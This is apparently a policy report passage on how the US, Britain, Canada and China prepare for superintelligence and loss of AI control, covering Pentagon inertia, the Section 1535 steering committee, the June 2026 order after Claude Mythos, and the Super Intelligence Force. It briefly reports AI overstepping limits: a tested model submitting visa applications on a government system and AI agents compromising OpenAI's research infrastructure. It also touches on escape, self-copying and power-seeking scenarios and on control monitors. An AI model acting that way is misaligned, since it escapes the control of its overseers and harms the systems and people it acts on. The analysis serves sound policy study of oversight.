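Researchers have tested how politicians respond to messages about AI, though not about superintelligence. Schiff and Schiff (2024) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails told a story about AI, some offered expert information, and others only introduced the think tank. The emails also framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers measured who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended an online seminar. Stories engaged the offices as well as expert information did, which is encouraging for anyone explaining AI to people without technical training. But both framings were already familiar, and clicking on a link requires no commitment.

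Researchers can also test briefings in person. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) used field experiments to measure how staff briefings affect the positions legislators take. A campaign like ControlAI's could do the same by randomly choosing which politicians hear the plain version.

Military colleges could run a similar test on planners for almost nothing, and Friedman's surveys show that officials there are willing to take part. An instructor could give half of a class a page describing an AI system escaping human control, and the other half a page on "challenges in AI assurance", then ask everyone to list the preparations they would make. If the lists were similar, the mild wording would be harmless. If only the officials with the plain page asked who can order a shutdown, ministries would have a good reason to change how they write.

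## Why security institutions are slow to act

An institution can understand a warning and still do nothing about it. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart traced what happened to 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence agencies, made in twelve major reports in the decade before the attacks of September 2001. By the day of the attacks, the government had fully adopted 35 of them and taken no action on 268.

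Zegart blamed this mainly on incentives and structure rather than on lazy or foolish officials. Large organisations resist change, politicians win few votes by reforming secret agencies, and American government divides power among so many offices that almost any of them can block a reform. The result is institutional inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep its missions, budgets and assumptions when circumstances change. Agencies resisted reform in the 1990s even though terrorists had already killed Americans. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so anyone proposing to plan for it should expect at least as much resistance.

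### Looking for an enemy

In a 1958 article, the political scientist J. David Singer expressed the way states perceive threats as a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

The formula "threat equals capability multiplied by intent" explains why Americans worry about Russian missiles and not French ones. But it works badly for an AI system that escapes from its developer. The system might be very capable, but no government has ordered it to attack, so an analyst who looks for hostile intent in the usual places will find none and calculate a threat of zero.

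Even politicians who take advanced AI seriously tend to look for a human opponent. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a well-informed letter about a new Pentagon committee on future AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He asked whether AI might speed up its own development so much that one side gained a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect a secret Chinese data centre. But all six subjects he suggested concern China or the competition with it, and he did not ask what the Pentagon would do if an American company lost control of a model.

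Security institutions are slow to act partly out of habit. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison tried to explain why the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in great secrecy but left the launch sites uncamouflaged, which let an American spy plane photograph them. His explanation was that the crews built the sites as they always had at home, without camouflage. He argued more generally that much of what looks like a government's decision results from organisations following their routines.

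Zegart found an example at the CIA, which was slow to put two suspected members of al-Qaeda on the government's watch list. In early 2000 the agency learned that one had a US visa and that the other had flown to Los Angeles, but it listed neither until August 2001. Both took part in the September 11 attacks the next month. The CIA had seldom needed to keep foreign suspects out of the country during the Cold War, so its officers did not routinely watch-list them. An officer who learns that an AI system has copied itself abroad will have even less of a routine to follow.

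### Problems that nobody owns

Superintelligence would concern intelligence agencies, cyber defenders, research offices and nuclear commanders, so each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with it. The Pentagon has had trouble tracking who is responsible even for the AI it already uses.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examines the Pentagon's efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. A working council is supposed to coordinate those efforts. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the staff who organised it had other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). During that gap, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought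 the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the audit, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council still has no charter that sets out who does what or how often it meets.

Reorganisation makes it harder to trace who is responsible for AI. The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 and replaced it in 2022 with an office whose head reported to the deputy secretary of defence. In August 2025 it moved that office down a level, under the official in charge of research. In autumn 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered AI to be renamed throughout the government.

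*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's website now names only its head and deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, the department's main AI system for command and intelligence. The department presumably knows who is in charge, but an AI company with an urgent warning might not know whom to call.

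### Money, people and attention

AI can change a great deal within one Pentagon budget cycle. Suppose that in July 2025, when the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark appeared, an official had proposed a team to follow AI's progress in mathematics. The team would have received its first funding in late 2027 at the earliest, more than a year after AI had nearly solved that tier.

Congress often adds to the delay by failing to pass a budget on time. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level and generally forbids new programmes. Officials can move money between existing programmes more quickly, but that leaves less for another programme, and large transfers need approval from Congress. A planner who cannot predict the technology two years ahead would do better to request staff and computing time than a study of one model's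 weaknesses, because staff and computing time will still be useful if the models change.

Staff are hard to find, however. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its work on responsible AI, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and according to Bot Mutiny, officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. According to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, the Pentagon cut about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, a tenth of the total, and had no plan for reviewing the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that cuts to the office that oversees weapons tests simplified some procedures but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes.

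Security institutions need to give the experts they hire a chance to advance. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen studied how armed forces adopt new ways of fighting. He found that in peacetime they succeeded when respected senior officers created a path to promotion for younger officers who specialised in the new method. Extra money and brilliant outsiders mattered less.

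Aircraft carriers are one of Rosen's main cases. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who had commanded a battleship before taking charge of American naval aviation in 1921, helped secure a law that reserved command of carriers for aviators. An ambitious young officer could then learn to fly without giving up hope of becoming an admiral. Britain had led the world in carriers in 1918, but its air force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades. As a result, few flyers rose to senior rank in the navy, and Britain fell behind.

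Rosen's method is slow because lieutenants take decades to become admirals. A defence ministry that expects AGI by 2030 cannot wait that long, but it can at least make sure spending two years on an AI planning team improves an officer's chances of promotion.

Ministers and generals have the least time of all. In December 1998, CIA director George Tenet wrote in a memorandum to senior colleagues that "we are at war" with al-Qaeda, and asked them to spare no resources or people. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that the memorandum had little overall effect.

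In autumn 2026 the Pentagon's leaders had many urgent problems. According to *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* (Tucker, 2026), their September progress report to Congress masked depleted arsenals and "strategic distractions". An official who has too few missiles this month has a good reason to postpone a meeting about superintelligent AI that may exist in 2030, and will probably have another good reason to postpone it next month.

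### Why an analyst might keep quiet

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability *p* of disaster. A false alarm would cost the analyst *F* in reputation, and staying silent before a real disaster would cost *S*. If correct judgements cost nothing, the expected cost of warning is (1 − *p*)*F* and the expected cost of silence is *pS*. Warning is the safer choice for the analyst only when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *S*).

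When the other analysts are silent too, they all share the blame, so *S* is small. If a false alarm would hurt the analyst nine times as much as shared silence, the analyst should speak up only when disaster is more than 90% likely. Yet a government might want to start preparing when the probability is 2%.

American officials have seen false alarms end careers. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu. David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control, feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and recommended vaccinating the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and several hundred of them developed a rare paralysing illness. The incoming administration dismissed Sencer early in 1977. By contrast, the government dismissed no senior official at the CIA or FBI for failing to detect the September 11 plot, and George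 Tenet remained director of the CIA until 2004.

Sencer had recommended a drastic measure, and might have kept his job if his false alarm had led only to more testing. Governments also sometimes punish officials for staying silent. The admiral and the general in charge at Pearl Harbor lost their commands within two weeks of the attack. They were easy to blame because everyone knew that defending Hawaii was their job. So if one official were responsible for superintelligence, at least that person would have more to lose by staying silent.

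### The committee in Section 1535

Congress tried to overcome several of these obstacles in Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. It ordered the defence secretary to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Banks wrote about and an earlier bill had named after AGI. The co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the department's second most senior civilian and second most senior military officer. Congress also named eleven other senior officials as members, including the deputy heads of the armed services and the chief financial officer. A fully attended meeting would bring together the people who would have to approve and fund a plan.

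Congress requires them to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI, and to forecast the technologies that could lead to it, from AI agents to chips modelled on the brain. They must also work out how such systems would affect military operations, and write a strategy for overseeing the systems that covers whether people could override them and what money, staff and infrastructure the department would need. Finally, they must analyse how adversaries' AI might develop and how to defend against it.

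| Date | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | The defence secretary sets up the committee |
| At least every three months | The committee meets |
| 31 January 2027 | The deputy secretary reports to Congress and publishes the unclassified part |
| 31 December 2027 | The committee ends |

In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the defence act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) think the committee could push the department to prepare for AGI, and note that similar committees have spurred action on software and autonomous systems. But Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own. If it met every three months, it might meet only three or four times before its report was due. Basumallik and colleagues fear that its busy members will send subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later.

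The report will also compete with many others. According to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, Congress required just over 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and more than 1,400 by 2020. Finding each new requirement and assigning it to the right team could take three to six months. In April a Pentagon science official described telling a short-staffed team to draft one such report with AI, and the team called the result its best report in five years. AI could well help the committee's staff with their forecasts too, but it cannot settle a disagreement between the army and the navy over who pays.

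If the committee does not say what money it needs until January 2027, the department would ordinarily begin spending that money in 2029, more than a year after the committee ends. Somebody else would have to defend the request in the meantime, and the law does not specify who.

Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days, or by early May. There seems to be no public reply. Basumallik and colleagues found that, as of 30 June, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a meeting. Nothing published since then appears to settle the matter, and the report is due in eight weeks. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either event, so the committee may be working without public notice. Members of Congress could find out by asking for its meeting dates and attendance lists.

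### Fewer people paid to look far ahead

The committee's progress matters more because in 2025 the Trump administration closed two other offices that might have done the same work.

President Nixon's administration created the Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to study how technology, economics and rival armed forces might change war over decades. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, less than 0.003% of what the Pentagon spends. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge to the United States several decades ahead. A 2016 study predicted that AI and robotics would make war faster and cheaper and reduce the advantage of expensive equipment such as $90 million jets (described in Defense One, *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic*, 2026). Ukraine has since used drones to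 destroy expensive Russian ships and air defences.

On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered the office closed. Breaking Defense (2025), which obtained the memo, reported that its civilian employees were to move to other "mission critical positions". A spokesperson tied the decision to cuts in research with no immediate use for weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) called the office secretive and sometimes opaque. The Pentagon suggested at the time that it would reopen the office in a different form, and it restored a smaller version in October.

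James Baker, the office's director for its last ten years, joined Anthropic in May 2026. He told Defense One that "we aren't spending enough time" on what would follow if AI systems began improving themselves, and called the survival of present institutions the greatest risk. As director, he had put such questions to defence secretaries.

The National Intelligence Council, which brings together analysis from across the American intelligence agencies, had a Strategic Futures Group that wrote *Global Trends*, a public report that looked about two decades ahead and had appeared roughly every four years since 1997. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced the group's closure as part of a plan to shrink her office. Her staff said that a draft of the next report broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. Nobody published the draft, so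 outsiders cannot judge this claim. No successor to the group has appeared in public. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that an acting director removed about 50 more people from the office in June 2026, which makes it less likely that someone there has quietly taken over the work.

This loss is easy to exaggerate. *Global Trends 2040*, the last edition, appeared in March 2021. Its definition of AI described AGI as a future system that might match or exceed human understanding and learning. It also listed "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the dangers that could damage life on a global scale, and called such events hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. None of its five scenarios for 2040 depended on AGI, so its treatment of AGI counts as a mention on the scale of preparation used here. But it was written almost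 two years before ChatGPT, and a 2025 edition would have given the agencies an obvious occasion to look at AGI again.

### Quick to adopt, slow to plan

The Pentagon can move fast when its leaders insist. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new "Barrier Removal Board" would target anything that slowed the spread of AI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

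In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the goals that people intend. Hegseth's ranking can be sensible for a tool that summarises reports. If the tool slants a summary, an officer can check the original, and an army that waits for a perfect tool may face an enemy already using an imperfect one. For a system much more capable than the people supervising it, imperfect alignment could mean loss of control, and people might be unable to correct the error afterwards. The ranking becomes more dangerous as AI improves, so the Pentagon needs to decide in advance when to stop applying it.

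The department has adopted commercial AI models faster than it has developed a standard way to assess them. Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff access to these models, in December 2025. By the end of August 2026, it offered Grok and ChatGPT as well as Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Congress had ordered a standard method for assessing the AI systems the department uses, but according to Basumallik and colleagues, the method isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will have released many new models by then. The definition of a major system also excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year, though a very powerful model might well be available to only a few people.

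Speed and caution need not conflict. Earlier Pentagon guidance stated that soldiers adopt AI faster when they trust it, and GAO takes the same view. But the Pentagon can give its staff new models within months, so bureaucracy alone cannot plausibly explain its failure to hold a quarterly meeting.

Security institutions have stronger incentives to buy AI than to plan for its consequences. Vendors promote AI, users notice the benefits within a week, and ministers can announce how many people have logged in. Successful planning means that officials know whom to call in a crisis that may never happen, and no company earns much from it.

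### When inertia is right

Armed forces have also suffered from changing too quickly. In the mid-1950s the US Army expected nuclear weapons to dominate the battlefield, so it rebuilt each of its divisions around five self-contained battle groups that could spread out to survive a nuclear strike. Commanders found these "pentomic" divisions hard to control and poorly suited to conventional war, and the army began replacing them within about five years. The army was right that nuclear weapons were important but wrong about how they would change the fighting. Officials who accept that superintelligence is plausible could make the same mistake by reorganising around a guess about what it will do.

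The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a more general defence of inertia in a 1984 article. People value organisations that do the same thing reliably, and the routines that make this possible also make an organisation hard to change. Reorganising destroys some of those routines before new ones work, so it can leave an organisation weaker for a while even if the new design is better. The Pentagon's AI office fits this description fairly well, since its managers did not expect to fill the vacant posts while they were restructuring. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond, who criticised Allison's book in 1992, added that routines let organisations do things too complicated for any individual. A navy, for example, should not improvise its handling of nuclear weapons in response to each new proposal.

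This defence of delay is strongest when a proposal would replace something that works and waiting would bring better evidence in time. A plan to disband tank brigades because superintelligence will make them obsolete deserves to wait years. The defence is much weaker when a proposal makes a small addition without disrupting what exists, such as assigning an analyst or agreeing who may order a shutdown. These measures take time to arrange, so delay could use up the warning time.

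Inertia can filter out fads only if someone examines the ideas it stops. British officials had a calculation to justify dropping the death ray. The Pentagon's steering committee would have to meet and study AGI before its members could defend a decision to advise against preparing for it, or revisit that decision when the evidence changed.

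## What governments have done so far, and what prompted them

In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to study AGI without an accident or attack to prompt it. Much of what the American government did over the following year came after specific events involving AI models. One model proved unusually good at breaking into software, another applied for visas, and others found flaws in the mathematics behind internet encryption. Britain, Canada and China acted for less dramatic reasons, and their records help to show whether governments prepare only after a scare.

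### The CIA prepares for a surprise

The CIA was discussing AGI before any of these events. In July 2025 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive but that the agency was preparing for it. He thought AGI could particularly affect cyberspace and drone warfare, and could reshape intelligence work as a whole.

He would not give specifics, but he said that the agency's science directorate, its research laboratories and In-Q-Tel, the investment firm it backs, were looking at many possible routes to AGI. This breadth is sensible because Chinese researchers are enlarging their language models, as American companies do, but also working on brain-computer interfaces and on robots controlled by powerful AI. An agency that watched only language models could miss a breakthrough in another area.

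China's progress seems to have been the main prompt. Earlier that year the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised its American competitors with a cheap and capable model. Ellis admitted that American intelligence had not watched foreign technology closely enough, and he described a race with China to build, protect and govern AI. He said the CIA was at least monitoring the subject. But he talked about AGI as something a country would own and use, and the published interview gives no sign that the CIA was working on the problem of an AI that nobody controls. He was much more specific about getting CIA staff to use AI in their daily work.

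### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's review that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found that its practical advantage in discovering them was unclear.

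On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also gave the government's cyber defence agency 30 days to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

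Trump also gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to show the government such a model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

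The order does not mention Mythos, but the connection is fairly strong. The order offers future developers roughly the procedure Anthropic had just followed, giving defenders access to a dangerous model before the public. In a summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned of models that can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help, a description that closely matches Mythos. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese academic analysis, calls Mythos an important case in American policy discussions and part of the background to the order. Without Mythos, the White House might still have acted, but probably not so soon or with such a narrow focus on hacking.

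In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, written for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2026) interprets the order and that week's memorandum on military AI as a move away from giving companies a relatively free hand. But Trump expressly ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence for new models, and Fudan University notes that earlier drafts contained a longer and stricter review. Mythos seems to have had more effect on what officials wanted to know about AI than on what they were willing to require of its makers.

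Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took a more forceful step, telling Anthropic that two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now subject to export controls. These applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. The department imposed them because it worried that Russian or Chinese military and intelligence services might get hold of the models. Anthropic switched off access worldwide and sent technical staff to negotiate, though it later resumed public releases.

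The American government can get a model withdrawn from the public within days, which would be useful in an emergency. But a letter about foreign customers would not stop a model that had escaped its developer's control and was running on computers the developer did not own.

The order covers only models that are good at hacking, which is an odd threshold for preparing for superintelligence. A model that could do most AI research by itself, or deceive its supervisors, would fall outside the order if it was a mediocre hacker. The threshold may still catch many such models, because a system that programs well enough to improve AI will probably also be good at breaking into computers. But officials who test only for hacking could miss the other abilities.

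### From "hoax" to the Super Intelligence Force

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. On 29 September he hosted AI executives at the White House, and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

The name exaggerates the change of mind because it uses Trump's new term for all AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord also uses the term this way. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord kept the country's approach of letting large AI developers regulate themselves.

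Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the leading members of the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, chairs it. The others are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

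The task force was given a broad job. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that the group would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and was also supposed to stop the government from regulating it too much. Trump wanted the group to consult consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies, which suggests that its purpose went beyond dealing with cyberattacks. With congressional elections a month away, reassuring voters was probably part of the purpose, although Trump gave no such reason.

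The Force got its first case before it had held an official meeting. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force's leaders responded by warning AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrections. The model had acted on a government system outside the company, though the few applications did little damage compared with a cyberattack. The warning suggests that officials thought they had learned of the incident too late.

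The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. That started the 120-day period, which ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the members asked the president's science advisers to assess three kinds of risk: attacks on computer networks and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The last of these might cover an AI that escapes from its developer, or little more than liability for a chatbot's bad advice.

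Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members have divided the work. Michael will build a system through which AI companies can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the September accord. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

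In November the Force returned to the subject of hacking. According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), members had discussed how to get critical industries to report attacks carried out with AI. The law that supports sharing such information was due to expire the next month.

On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on the dates that the September accord had left open for the companies' promises. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary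 and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor whether models are aligned in critical areas and prevent them from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". These controls come much closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the June order. But each company will hire its own auditor and set its own standards, which are due twelve days before the Force's time is up.

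If Michael's system works, a company whose model escaped would know which official to tell, but nothing public shows what that official would do next. The Force has begun to organise monitoring but has not produced a contingency plan.

### A plan for one machine that helped against another

American agencies had spent years preparing for a quantum computer that could break today's encryption. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster. An earlier deadline in the changeover was a month away, on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages, which they could store until they could read them. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale now might be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift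 to quantum-resistant encryption*).

The sudden urgency came largely from AI. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said each had found mathematical flaws in some widely used internet encryption while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government first and consulted it about what to publish. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

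The public received confusing signals. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) contrasted the NSA's notice with an official joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, since a message stolen today might become readable only in several years, but a reader could easily take one as an alarm and the other as a denial. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. A rehearsal might have exposed the apparent conflict, because participants would have had to draft both statements and read them side by side.

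The technical preparation went much better. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, started an open competition to find encryption that a quantum computer could not break. It published the first finished standards in 2024, when the White House estimated that moving civilian agencies to them would cost about $7 billion over ten years. No quantum computer had come close to being a threat. AI models then found weaknesses in the mathematics behind the older encryption. The new standards rest on different mathematics, so governments could switch to them. If NIST had waited for proof that a dangerous quantum computer existed, governments would have had much less to switch to in December 2026.

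This is the best recent evidence that planning for a machine that does not exist can be worthwhile, even when the trouble comes from a different machine. It also involved some luck, because AI might have found a weakness in the new mathematics instead of the old, and it still may. Anthropic has recently published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind most of the new standards, though the company says they are unrelated to the weaknesses. Otto therefore values being able to replace any algorithm quickly more than trusting a particular one.

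### Britain starts with the argument

Britain began preparing for a loss of control over AI before any system could cause one. In November 2023 it hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test models. ChatGPT had become famous within the previous year, so ministers had seen that AI was improving quickly. But no model had escaped or attacked anything, and ministers relied largely on researchers' warnings about where the technology could lead.

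A House of Lords Library briefing describes what followed. The institute's control team designs ways to stop AI from undermining its supervisors, for example by having people check any behaviour that an automatic monitor flags as suspicious. Its alignment team funds research on making AI follow human intentions with little or no supervision. The science ministry's Central AI Risk Function works with the institute to reduce the likelihood and impact of such risks.

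The government also commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for an emergency in which people lose control of an AI system. In its July 2025 report, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that developers have procedures for raising the alarm and fast, flexible ways to contain a system, and that governments consider making reports compulsory. This comes closer to a contingency plan than anything the American government has published, but a minister would still have to turn the advice into orders for particular officials.

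Parliament became involved partly because the head of MI5 had also warned of AI that might evade human control. Lord Fairfax of Cameron then submitted a question for a short debate on 8 January 2026, asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Such debates require a minister to answer in public but do not commit the government to anything. By then more than 100 parliamentarians supported ControlAI, whose statement calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security.

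Ministers replied in writing and in committee that they took the subject seriously, but they did not produce a law. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a committee of MPs that she was considering specific areas where the government might act, "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

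In a speech on 30 November 2026, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

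The compact is only a proposal, and Burnham indicated that he wanted international principles before a British AI law. The committee may matter more to planners, because a prime minister can decide which department acts in an emergency. The institute that understands the models is part of the science ministry, but if a rogue system had to be cut off, the police, the intelligence services and the energy ministry might all have to help.

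### Canada and China

In February 2024, Yoshua Bengio told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that AI with superhuman intelligence might arrive within two decades or even a few years. The committee was studying a bill to regulate AI, and Bengio urged Parliament to pass a law quickly, even an imperfect one. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

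Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. In 2025 the institute joined Britain's in backing an international fund for alignment research, which could help keep a superintelligence under control. Canada acted without waiting for an incident, influenced by its own scientists and by allies that were setting up similar institutes.

China's official texts on the subject are surprisingly explicit. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued a safety framework warning that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The closest equivalent in the American *Annual Threat Assessment* of 2026 is the sentence about humans maintaining control of machines.

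China has also put AI into its emergency planning. Its revised national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. That April, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

These Chinese texts rank higher on the scale of preparation than most American ones, but it is hard to tell how much preparation has taken place. An entry in a national plan could mean that officials in every province know what to do, or only that someone added a phrase to the document. Chinese officials also use "AI safety" to cover political content that the party dislikes, so some of the work under that name has nothing to do with loss of control.

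### Do governments need a demonstration?

Officials seldom said what prompted their governments to act, so this table lists the most likely prompts. The last column gives the highest step of preparation that outsiders can see.

| Action | Likely prompt | Danger it addresses | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA's work on AGI, 2025 | A rival's conduct | Being surprised by a breakthrough | Monitoring |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Demonstration by Mythos | Hacking with AI | Written plan |
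| Super Intelligence Force | Political pressure, then the visa incident | Risks of current AI | Monitoring |
| NSA's call of December 2026 | Demonstration by unreleased models | Broken encryption | Funded preparation |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Argument | Several, including loss of control | Funded research |
| Manchester Compact | Argument | Loss of control | Mention |
| Canada's institute | Argument and allies' example | Advanced AI in general | Funded research |
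| China's emergency plan | Argument | AI accidents in general | An entry in a written plan |

Governments clearly acted fastest in response to demonstrations. After Mythos, Trump gave agencies 30 and 60 days to act, whereas Congress gave the Pentagon's steering committee more than a year to write a report. But the British and Canadian governments were funding research on advanced AI years before there was an incident to respond to. Arguments seem able to persuade governments to fund research, issue declarations and form committees, while demonstrations are better at getting officials to set short deadlines.

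Governments responded when officials could see at once that a problem was some agency's responsibility. Mythos threatened software that government agencies have to defend, the visa applications went to the State Department, and the NSA is responsible for encryption. An impressive demonstration is not enough by itself to prompt a response. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was stronger evidence of general intelligence than the visa applications were, yet no security agency is known to have changed its plans because of it. A superintelligence whose first achievements were in biology or persuasion might get a slower response.

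The record is too short to prove any of this. It also leaves out demonstrations that prompted no government action, which attract less notice. After AI agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, outsiders could not link any government response to the incident as clearly as they can link the June order to Mythos. The effects of argument and demonstration are also hard to separate, because officials who had already heard warnings about AI and hacking may have understood Mythos more quickly.

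A second explanation for what governments have done so far is that they respond to the danger they have seen, mostly hacking, and do not extend their plans to superintelligence. The June order and the NSA's announcement both fit this explanation well.

That explanation fits governments' work on control less well. The Super Intelligence Force has asked its scientific advisers about control, and companies have promised to watch for models that stray into other systems. Britain has studied loss of control for years. Governments have started to shift their focus from hacking to control, but mainly for models like today's. They have published very little about what they would do if a system were more capable than the people trying to contain it.

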